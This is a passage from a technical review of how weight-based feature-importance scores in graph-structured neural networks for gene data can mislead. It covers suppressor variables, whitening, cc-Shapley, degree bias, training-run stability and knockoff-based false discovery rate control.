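On brain scans with artificial lesions, the ranking of the methods depended on how much of the image was scored. Scores measured how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, so lower is better. Over the whole image, PatternLocal scored 0.166, LIME 0.171 and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, 0.101. When only regions with importance above 0.9 counted, PatternLocal improved to 0.102, against 0.196 for LIME and 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83%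 of PatternLocal's remaining importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings against the known answers, which aren't available for real patients.

Another approach is to remove the correlations before training by whitening, which replaces the inputs with mixtures of them that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied four forms of whitening and a related technique to small images of the same shapes, and tested 16 explanation methods. Three forms of whitening brought average performance almost back to its level with uncorrelated noise, but the benefit varied widely between explanation methods.

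The two-gene example shows why whitening helps without curing the problem. One of the successful forms, sphering, gives

$$z_1 = \frac{2x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt5} = \frac{2s + d}{\sqrt5}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{3x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt5} = \frac{2d - s}{\sqrt5}.$$

The best weights are now 0.89 and −0.45, so the second weight is only half as large as the first. For uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1, weights and activation patterns are the same, so both weights correctly show where the signal is. But whitening has mixed some of the disease signal into $z_2$, so $z_2$ is no longer the second gene, and someone who reads its weight as that gene's importance is still misled.

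The related technique of partial regression replaces each input with the part that the others can't predict. In the two-input theory of Clark and colleagues, it was the only one of the five to give the suppressor a weight of zero. But it was among the least helpful on images, and they explain that the two-input result doesn't carry over to more inputs. On gene data, full whitening has to invert the covariance matrix of all the genes, which is impossible without further assumptions when there are more genes than patients. An activation pattern doesn't require this inversion.

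Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain suppression causally. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. Once a doctor knows glucose is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the meal already explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look like evidence against diabetes, though one breakfast does not affect whether someone has the disease. This is an example of collider bias, an association that appears between two causes when their common effect is held fixed.

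Their cc-Shapley values measure a feature's importance while setting the other features from outside instead of observing them. An artificially set glucose level contains no information about its usual causes, so carbohydrates get an importance of zero. In a second invented example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley values reversed this. In real measurements of eight proteins, PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Ordinary Shapley values made it look mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley values kept it positive.

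The method requires information about which features cause which, and a network of protein interactions doesn't normally include this. It also requires fitting two new models for each feature and each subset of the other features. Eight features give 128 subsets per feature, so the method is impractical for thousands of genes. Because the scores come from new models fitted to predict the outcome, they describe the data and can't explain a particular trained network.

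Haufe is an author of all three proposals and of both earlier tests. Most of this evidence therefore comes from Haufe and his collaborators, who count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

### Neighbours that cancel noise in a graph filter

A graph filter that subtracts a neighbour's value from a node's own value has the weights (1, −1), as in the two-gene example. A neighbour may therefore get a large weight only because it cancels noise that the two nodes share. None of the studies above tested graph filters, so this is an inference from the algebra. The closest evidence comes from brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that linear models often give weight to sources with no relevant signal because this cancels correlated noise.

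Suppose the task is to recover the signal $s_i$ at node $i$. The node has the value $s_i + d$ and its neighbour $j$ has the value $s_j + d$, where $s_i$, $s_j$ and $d$ are independent and each has a variance of 1. The best weights are 0.67 for the node and −0.33 for the neighbour, although the neighbour's value by itself contains no information about $s_i$.

Shared noise can even reverse the usual reading of a filter. Suppose the two signals have a correlation of 0.5, as they might in a graph where neighbours tend to share a label.

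| | Node itself | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| Activation pattern | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The filter subtracts the neighbour's value, so someone reading its coefficients would conclude that neighbours tend to differ. The activation pattern correctly shows a positive association. In this simple model, with equal noise at both nodes, the neighbour's weight is negative whenever the noise is more strongly correlated between neighbours than the signal is. A high-pass filter therefore reflects the noise as much as the labels.

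Graph-masked gene models can have the same problem, because neighbouring genes can easily share technical noise as well as biology. A weight from gene C to gene B's hidden unit that only cancels noise would still raise gene B's score under graph connection weights and gene C's score under MOTGNN's formula. Both scores also drop the weight's negative sign, which might have hinted that it was cancelling noise.

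### What a large weight on a suppressor does tell us

For understanding the model, the weight of −1 on the second gene is correct, because the model does use this suppressor. If a hospital stopped measuring the gene, the error of the two-gene model would rise from zero to 1, as large as if the model always predicted the average. Someone choosing genes for a diagnostic test would therefore want to keep it. Someone moving the model to another hospital would also want to know about it, because the correction could fail if the disturbance affected the two genes differently there. The activation pattern assigns this gene zero, which hides the model's dependence on it. The mistake is to read the weight as evidence that the gene is a biomarker or a drug target.

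The second gene is also informative in a narrower sense. Although $x_2$ has no association with the disease by itself, it helps predict the disease once $x_1$ is known, because it can be used to estimate how much of $x_1$ is disturbance. It therefore passes the stricter statistical test of whether a feature adds information to the others. Methods that give $x_2$ a non-zero score aren't necessarily broken, but they measure a kind of importance that biologists rarely have in mind when they look for disease genes.

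Wilming and colleagues accept that it can be useful to know that a model relies on an input, for example when looking for faults, but they argue that nobody can understand that reliance without looking at the data. They seem right, because a model could also have the weights (1, −1) if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated and the outcome depended on the difference between them. Both genes would then be associated with the outcome, and nobody could distinguish the two cases by looking only at the weights.

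Activation patterns have the opposite weakness because they can highlight inputs that the model ignores. If we add a third gene, $x_3 = s + e$, where $e$ is independent noise, its best weight is zero because the first two genes already recover the signal exactly. Changing its value then never changes the output, but its activation pattern is 1, the same as for the first gene. The pattern is useful for finding genes related to the disease but wrong as an account of what the model uses.

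For some models, the pattern contains no information about the model. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights so that the pattern, $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$, equals the covariance between each input and the true outcome in the training data, which can be computed without training a model. The pattern and this covariance differ when a penalty or a nonlinear network keeps the model from fitting the data in this way, and *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* stresses the distinction in a study of predicting age from brain connections. But the closer the two are, the less reason there is to derive a gene ranking from a graph model instead of correlating each gene with the disease.

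A covariance also misses features that matter only in combination. If two genes each take the values +1 and −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither gene covaries with the outcome, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe use a similar product to argue that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. An activation pattern doesn't separate causes of the disease from its consequences either.

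Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that are both associated with the outcome and important to the model. Among the three genes, this selects only $x_1$. It leaves out $x_2$, which the model needs, and $x_3$, which is related to the disease. The resulting list of candidates is therefore cautious, but it doesn't fully describe the model or the disease.

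## Whether high scores recover the features that matter

Algebra shows how a weight-based score can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Simulated data can help because the researchers decide which features affect the outcome. They train a model, rank the features by score and check how close to the top the right ones are. With real patient data, researchers don't know which features are the right ones, so they rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the top genes share a biological function or rank near the top again when the model is retrained.

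### Measuring recovery

Most studies report one or both of two measures. The first, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. It is the same measure as the AUC for predictions, but applied to features instead of patients.

PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of features so far that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant features that have appeared so far. Suppose two of five features are relevant and a score ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first relevant feature and 2/4 at the second, so PR-AUC is 0.75. The relevant feature ranks higher in four of the six pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant feature, so ROC-AUC is 0.67.

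In a long list of features, a random ranking gets a PR-AUC close to the share that are relevant. A PR-AUC of 0.7 is therefore excellent if 5% of the features are relevant but no better than guessing if 70% are.

### Two simulations with known answers

To test forgeNet, Kong and Yu simulated 5,000 features and 400 samples. They grew a feature graph by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs. Directly linked features had a correlation of 0.6, and more distant ones had weaker correlations. Kong and Yu picked one to five hubs and some of each hub's neighbours as the true predictors, and used only these features in the formula for the outcome.

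GEDFN, the model that introduced graph connection weights, ranked the features best by PR-AUC when it had the true graph. With a random graph, it ranked them worse than forgeNet did. The rankings from forgeNet were about as good as those from the tree models that supplied its graph, so the network's weights added little to the trees' rankings.

Kong and Yu counted the neighbours of true predictors as relevant too, because their correlation with the predictors makes them informative about the outcome. This changes the task a great deal:

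| True predictors | Relevant features, with neighbours | PR-AUC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 208.8 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 460.4 | 0.09 |
| 45 | 615.4 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 717.8 | 0.14 |
| 75 | 864.7 | 0.17 |

More than 90% of the features counted as relevant play no part in producing the outcome. In the first row, a score could rank all the neighbours at the top and all 15 true predictors at the bottom and still reach a PR-AUC of about 0.93. Counting neighbours as relevant is reasonable if the aim is to find genes associated with a disease, but it makes the result much less useful to someone who wants to know which gene in a neighbourhood to study.

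Yang and colleagues used easier data for engGNN, with 5,000 samples and only 250 to 1,000 features. They took 80% of the initial predictors from the more central half of the graph, the nodes with the shortest average distance to all others. They then added every neighbour of these predictors and gave each one its own effect on the outcome, so the neighbours were relevant here. The table shows the results for 1,000 features, 100 of them initial predictors.

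| Model | Graph | AUC for prediction | ROC-AUC for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| engGNN | True graph and boosted trees | 0.980 | 0.654 |
| GEDFN | True graph | 0.975 | 0.653 |
| GEDFN | Boosted trees | 0.978 | near 0.50 |
| GEDFN | Random forest | 0.978 | near 0.50 |
| Ordinary neural network | None | 0.970 | near 0.50 |
| Gradient boosting | None | 0.964 | near 0.50 |
| Random forest | None | 0.942 | near 0.50 |

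engGNN put a relevant feature above an irrelevant one about two times in three. That is clearly better than the models without the true graph, but a gene list of this quality would contain many errors. The tree-based graph evidently added nothing to recovery, since GEDFN did equally well with the true graph alone.

Prediction accuracy and feature recovery were also only weakly related. GEDFN predicted slightly better with a graph built from boosted trees than with the true graph, but its feature ranking with the boosted-tree graph was close to random. A model can't reach an AUC of 0.978 without using informative features, so the features it used must have matched the official list of relevant ones poorly. Correlation between the features probably explains part of this mismatch.

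With a fifth of the features as initial predictors, engGNN reached a PR-AUC of 0.860, against 0.741 for GEDFN with boosted trees and 0.737 for the random forest. Yang and colleagues describe the other two as far behind. But a random ranking has a PR-AUC close to the share of features that are relevant, so if those two methods were again ranking almost at random, about 74% of the features counted as relevant. engGNN's improvement from 0.74 to 0.86 would then be on a task where most features are correct answers.

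### Well-connected features score higher anyway

In engGNN's simulation, only the models with the true graph recovered the important features well. The graph may have helped them learn more from the data, but the score could also have favoured the right features even if the models had learned nothing.

In engGNN's score, a gene with $d$ neighbours has $2(d+1)$ terms, two for each neighbour and two for the self-loop. Before training, all the weights are random and have the same average size $a$, so the expected score is $2(d+1)a$, which is $12a$ for a gene with five neighbours and $102a$ for one with 50. An untrained network therefore ranks genes almost exactly by degree. Training changes the weights, but a gene with ten times as many terms still has a large advantage.

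In both simulations, a high degree was also a good sign that a feature was relevant, because Kong and Yu started from hubs and Yang and colleagues favoured central nodes when choosing the initial predictors. Including the predictors' neighbours strengthens the link between degree and relevance, even when the initial predictors are chosen at random. A node is relevant if it or one of its neighbours is an initial predictor. If a random tenth of nodes are initial predictors, the chance of being relevant is 27% for a node with two neighbours and 89% for a node with 20.

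As a rough estimate, in a large preferential-attachment graph where every new node makes two links, ranking nodes by degree alone would identify a random tenth of the nodes and all their neighbours with an ROC-AUC of about 0.64. The figure is about 0.63 with one link per new node and about 0.65 with three. engGNN's 0.654 is hardly better. The estimate ignores the preference for central nodes, but it suggests that a ranking that uses no patient data might match the trained model. Neither study included a ranking by degree in its comparisons.

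Kong and Yu's test with a random graph can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a random graph removes both the useful information about which features belong together and the relationship between degree and relevance. A more informative test would keep the true graph and choose poorly connected nodes as the true predictors.

Kong and Yu came close to such a test in the preprint of their GEDFN paper, where they also scattered the true predictors over the graph instead of grouping them around hubs. They measured prediction there, but not recovery. GEDFN's average lead over an ordinary neural network was 0.039 in AUC with grouped predictors and 0.031 with scattered ones. Their figures show scattering bringing GEDFN down to the ordinary network's level only for the largest number of predictors, although Kong and Yu write as if this were the overall result. Much of GEDFN's advantage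 in prediction may therefore come from having far fewer weights rather than from true predictors being neighbours.

Zhu and colleagues use a penalty in GCW to keep well-connected nodes from affecting the result too much, but it corrects only for the largest hubs. In a preferential-attachment graph of 5,000 nodes with two links per new node, only about a dozen nodes reach the usual limit of 50 connections. forgeNet and engGNN have no penalty.

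Dividing each sum by its number of terms would remove the advantage of well-connected genes, but poorly connected genes would then be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, because an average of three weights varies more by chance than an average of 40.

### Shared functions among the top genes

With real data, the most common check is pathway enrichment. Researchers count how many of the highest-scoring genes belong to a known pathway, a group of genes that work together, and test whether a random list of the same length would be likely to contain as many.

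Of engGNN's top 1,000 genes for Alzheimer's disease, 354 were in the pathway database, and 29 of these belonged to the calcium signalling pathway. That pathway contains 240 of the database's 8,191 genes, so a random list of 354 would include about ten. The excess is too large to be chance, and other research links calcium signalling to Alzheimer's disease. But the list also included 17 genes from the pathway for oocyte meiosis, the division of egg cells, where about six would be expected. That pathway presumably appears because it shares general signalling genes with pathways such as calcium signalling. If such genes are well connected in the brain network, a list of the network's most connected genes could show the same pattern without any patient data.

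Kong and Yu compared the top genes from five methods that predicted three-year survival in breast cancer. They tested about 500 genes per method and listed the three enriched processes that contained the most selected genes:

| Method | Top processes |
|---|---|
| forgeNet with random forest | Protein stability; cutting of RNA; toxin transport |
| Random forest | DNA binding in transcription; embryonic body formation; changes to tubulin |
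| forgeNet with gradient boosting | Long-chain fatty acids; transport of organic acids; phosphatidylcholine |
| Gradient boosting | Making fatty acids; estrogen receptor signalling; fibroblast migration |
| Lasso regression | Secretion; pyruvate; making nicotinamide nucleotides |

No process appears twice, although fatty acids come up for both methods based on gradient boosting. Kong and Yu connected most of the results to breast cancer, including protein stability, which they say nobody had previously linked to survival. When such different lists all seem plausible, plausibility is weak evidence of which method found the right genes. Estrogen receptor signalling, perhaps the most obvious process for this disease, came from plain gradient boosting rather than either graph model. Kong and Yu also used a lenient threshold, accepting p-values below 0.005, which about five in every 1,000 unrelated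 processes would pass by chance.

Their earlier preprint made enrichment even easier to find. They took the top 5% of genes, added their direct neighbours, divided this network into tightly connected groups and tested the top genes in each group for enrichment. Genes close together in a protein network tend to share functions, so some enrichment was likely whatever the score measured.

Zhu and colleagues instead examined evolutionary relationships and found that GEDFN's top 50 gut microbes were more closely related to one another than those chosen by two tree-based methods. They speculate that this could reflect a shared function. However, the graph linked microbes that tend to occur together. If related microbes often occur together, a score that sums over links could favour groups of relatives simply because of how it is calculated. The overlap with a random forest is better evidence, because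 the forest doesn't use the graph. The two top-50 lists shared 25 microbes, whereas two random lists of 50 from the 736 would share about three.

Networks with scrambled connections provide a more direct test of enrichment. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, built a network whose hidden units stand for proteins and whose connections are known regulatory relationships. They trained it to recognise from gene activity whether T cells had received a signal through their receptor, and scored each protein from the trained weights. They then shuffled the connections while keeping the network's overall structure. The highest-scoring proteins in the shuffled networks were about as enriched for known regulators of the receptor as those in the real network, even when the shuffled networks were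 trained on artificial inputs with no information about T cells. The real network was among the most enriched only after Fortelny and Bock corrected for network structure.

### Agreement between training runs

A network starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same data gives different final weights. Fortelny and Bock demonstrate this problem in a small simulated network where two hidden units carry the same information. Over repeated runs, the two units' scores had a correlation of −0.79, so when one scored high, the other tended to score low, although they were equally useful.

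Dropout, which switches off random units during training, largely solved this. The network could no longer depend on one of the two units, so it used both, and the correlation rose to 0.99. In the T cell network, the median correlation between the scores of two runs was 0.737 without dropout and 0.912 when 10% of units were switched off at a time. The AUC for prediction was practically the same, at 0.984 and 0.982, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee stable scores.

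Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, repeated the test on two published models. P-NET predicts whether prostate cancer has spread, using a network of 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. They retrained it 50 times with different starting weights, and all the new networks were about as accurate as the published one. Many scores stayed similar, but in two of the six layers, the most important unit in the published network ranked second in the new ones. The scores were far less stable in DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of runs ranked the units in almost opposite order.

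The problem also affects scores that aren't based on weights, such as P-NET's, which measure effects on the output. Researchers seldom check for it. Of the 25 biology-structured models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one came from a study that had trained it repeatedly. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a 2025 critical review, still warns that interpretations can change considerably with the starting weights or the split between training and test data, especially with few samples.

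The evidence for simpler weight-based scores is thin. Shen, Plested and Gedeon (2021), in *Feature Selection on Thermal-stress Dataset*, averaged such a score over 20 runs and attributed the low rank of an apparently useful feature to the starting weights. But their network recognised stress with only 53.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was little for a score to recover. The studies of graph-masked gene models mostly report averages over runs or data splits, which don't show how closely the separate gene lists agree.

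Averaging does make a ranking more repeatable. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two separate sets of $R$ runs have a correlation of about

$$\frac{R\,r}{1 + (R-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.737$ and ten runs, this is 0.97, so Kong's averaging over ten runs for GEDFN was a sensible precaution. But averaging removes only errors that differ between runs, so if every run favours hubs, the average will too.

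### Subtracting the effect of the network's structure

To measure that shared error, Fortelny and Bock trained the same network on control inputs, which are artificial data in which every input predicts the outcome equally well. Any difference between the units' scores must then come from the network's structure. In a simulated network, a hidden unit connected to eight lower units scored higher on control inputs than one connected to two, although neither had better information.

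To test P-NET, Esser-Skala and Fortelny altered the data so that every gene had a mutation and extra copies in all the patients whose cancer had spread, and neither in the others. This made every gene equally predictive, but some units still consistently scored far higher than others, and the scores had a correlation of 0.25 with the original ones. The researchers also shuffled the outcomes between patients, which leaves the real gene data intact but removes any true relationship with the disease. The network then predicted no better than chance, but its scores were about as large as the original ones and had a correlation of 0.48 with them.

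P-NET adjusts its scores for each unit's degree, the number of connections it has. The adjusted scores in these results were still strongly related to a unit's position in the whole network, such as how many other units can reach it, so correcting for degree alone isn't always enough.

To correct the scores for the network's structure, researchers train the network many times on the real data and equally often on the same data with shuffled outcomes. They put both sets of scores on the same scale, average each gene's scores within each set, and subtract the shuffled-data average from the real-data average. A gene with a positive result matters more than expected from the network's structure.

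In P-NET, *AR*, the gene for the androgen receptor, kept a high score after correction, which fits its central role in prostate cancer. *TP53*, which is also on Kong's GEDFN list for breast cancer, had a high original score but a negative corrected one. This doesn't prove that *TP53* is irrelevant, because a gene can be both well connected and important for the disease, and a gene mutated in many patients gives a network more to fit even when the outcomes are random.

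Esser-Skala and Fortelny then trained P-NET separately on four types of cancer. The original scores were similar in all four, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.83. After the correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That is probably right, but subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations, and different cancers may share some genes that help them spread. The high correlations before the correction are the clearer finding, and they make the overlap between Kong's gene lists for breast and kidney cancer look less like shared biology.

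Esser-Skala and Fortelny expect this bias mainly in scores for hidden units, not inputs. GCW is nominally a score for inputs, but it adds up the weights of each gene's hidden unit, so the concern applies to it too. Training GEDFN on shuffled outcomes would be a simple way to test GCW for this bias.

### Adding features that are known to be irrelevant

A ranking doesn't show where the relevant features end. A cutoff such as the top 1% is arbitrary, and there is a top 1% even if no feature matters. Artificial features that can't be related to the outcome can be added as a reference point, because a relevant feature should at least score higher than they do.

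SurvNet, a method by Song and Li, aims to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. It adds as many artificial features as real ones, using values shuffled from the real data. It trains a network on both, removes the features with the lowest scores, and continues training. At each stage it estimates the FDR from the artificial features that remain. If 80 features are left and seven are artificial, probably about seven of the 73 real ones are irrelevant too, so the estimate is 7/73, or about 0.10. The process stops when the estimate falls below the chosen limit.

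They tested SurvNet on simulated data with 784 features, 64 of them relevant, and a limit of 0.1:

| Data | Relevant features kept | Actual FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features whose averages differ between classes | 61.9 | 0.105 |
| Correlated image pixels whose averages differ between classes | 59.4 | 0.107 |
| Features that differ only in how much they vary | 23.0 | 0.114 |
| Continuous outcome with nonlinear effects | 64.0 | 0.097 |

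The FDR stayed close to the limit in all four cases. In the third, SurvNet lost most of the relevant features because the first network was hardly better than guessing and couldn't separate them from the irrelevant ones. When Song and Li ran SurvNet repeatedly on real images of handwritten digits, pairs of selections overlapped by about 77% on average, so controlling the FDR doesn't make the list fully stable.

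SurvNet scores features by how strongly the loss responds to them, so its success doesn't support weight-based scores. DeepPINK does use weights. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, pair each feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the outcome. The first layer combines feature $j$ and its knockoff using two weights, $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$, which start out equal. An ordinary network then processes the combined values. Lu and colleagues multiply the later weights along the paths to the output and add the products to get $w_j$, and compare

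$$W_j = (z_j w_j)^2 - (\tilde z_j w_j)^2 .$$

A relevant feature should score higher than its knockoff and get a large positive $W_j$. An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score higher or lower, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive values are false. Suppose 50 features have a $W_j$ above some threshold $t$ and nine have a $W_j$ below $-t$. Adding one to the nine to be conservative gives an estimated FDR of 10/50, or 0.2.

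This score also avoids GCW's scale problem because it uses path products. A feature and its knockoff share the same $w_j$, so their scores can be compared fairly.

Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK with 1,000 samples, ten relevant features and a false discovery rate (FDR) limit of 0.2. The outcome was a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. Power is the share of relevant features that a method finds.

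| Features | DeepPINK: FDR | DeepPINK: power | Ordinary network: FDR | Ordinary network: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The ordinary network received the same features and knockoffs but had no paired layer. It made few false discoveries, mainly because it selected very few features. This is good evidence that weights can identify relevant features when the architecture sets up a fair comparison, and that adding knockoffs to an existing model may not be enough.

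Gene data would be harder to handle than the simulated features, which followed a normal distribution with a simple pattern of correlations, making good knockoffs easy to construct. Even with normally distributed data, strongly correlated genes are a problem. If two genes have a correlation of 0.95, knockoffs that preserve it and treat both genes alike must each have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gene they copy. The network then has to distinguish each gene from a near duplicate, and it will often fail to select genes that matter.

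DeepPINK also defines relevance differently from forgeNet's simulation. Lu and colleagues count a feature as irrelevant if it adds nothing once the relevant ones are known, so the neighbours that Kong and Yu counted as correct answers would be false discoveries. In the case with 15 true predictors, a list of all 209 features that Kong and Yu counted as relevant would be perfect by their definition but have an FDR of about 93% by DeepPINK's. A suppressor variable counts as relevant under DeepPINK's definition, so the method can correctly select it.

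Research on these methods continues, for example in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). *GRIP2* (2026) measures the false discovery rate and power. It also measures stability, by checking how much the selected features overlap when the noise and starting weights change. It compares its method with DeepPINK and others, whose scores it also averages over several runs.

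Knockoffs could also help with the degree problem in a graph-masked layer. If each knockoff had the same number of connections as the gene it copies, a gene could no longer outscore its knockoff just by being a hub. SurvNet's shuffled features have no predefined connections in a gene network, so a researcher would first have to decide how to connect them.
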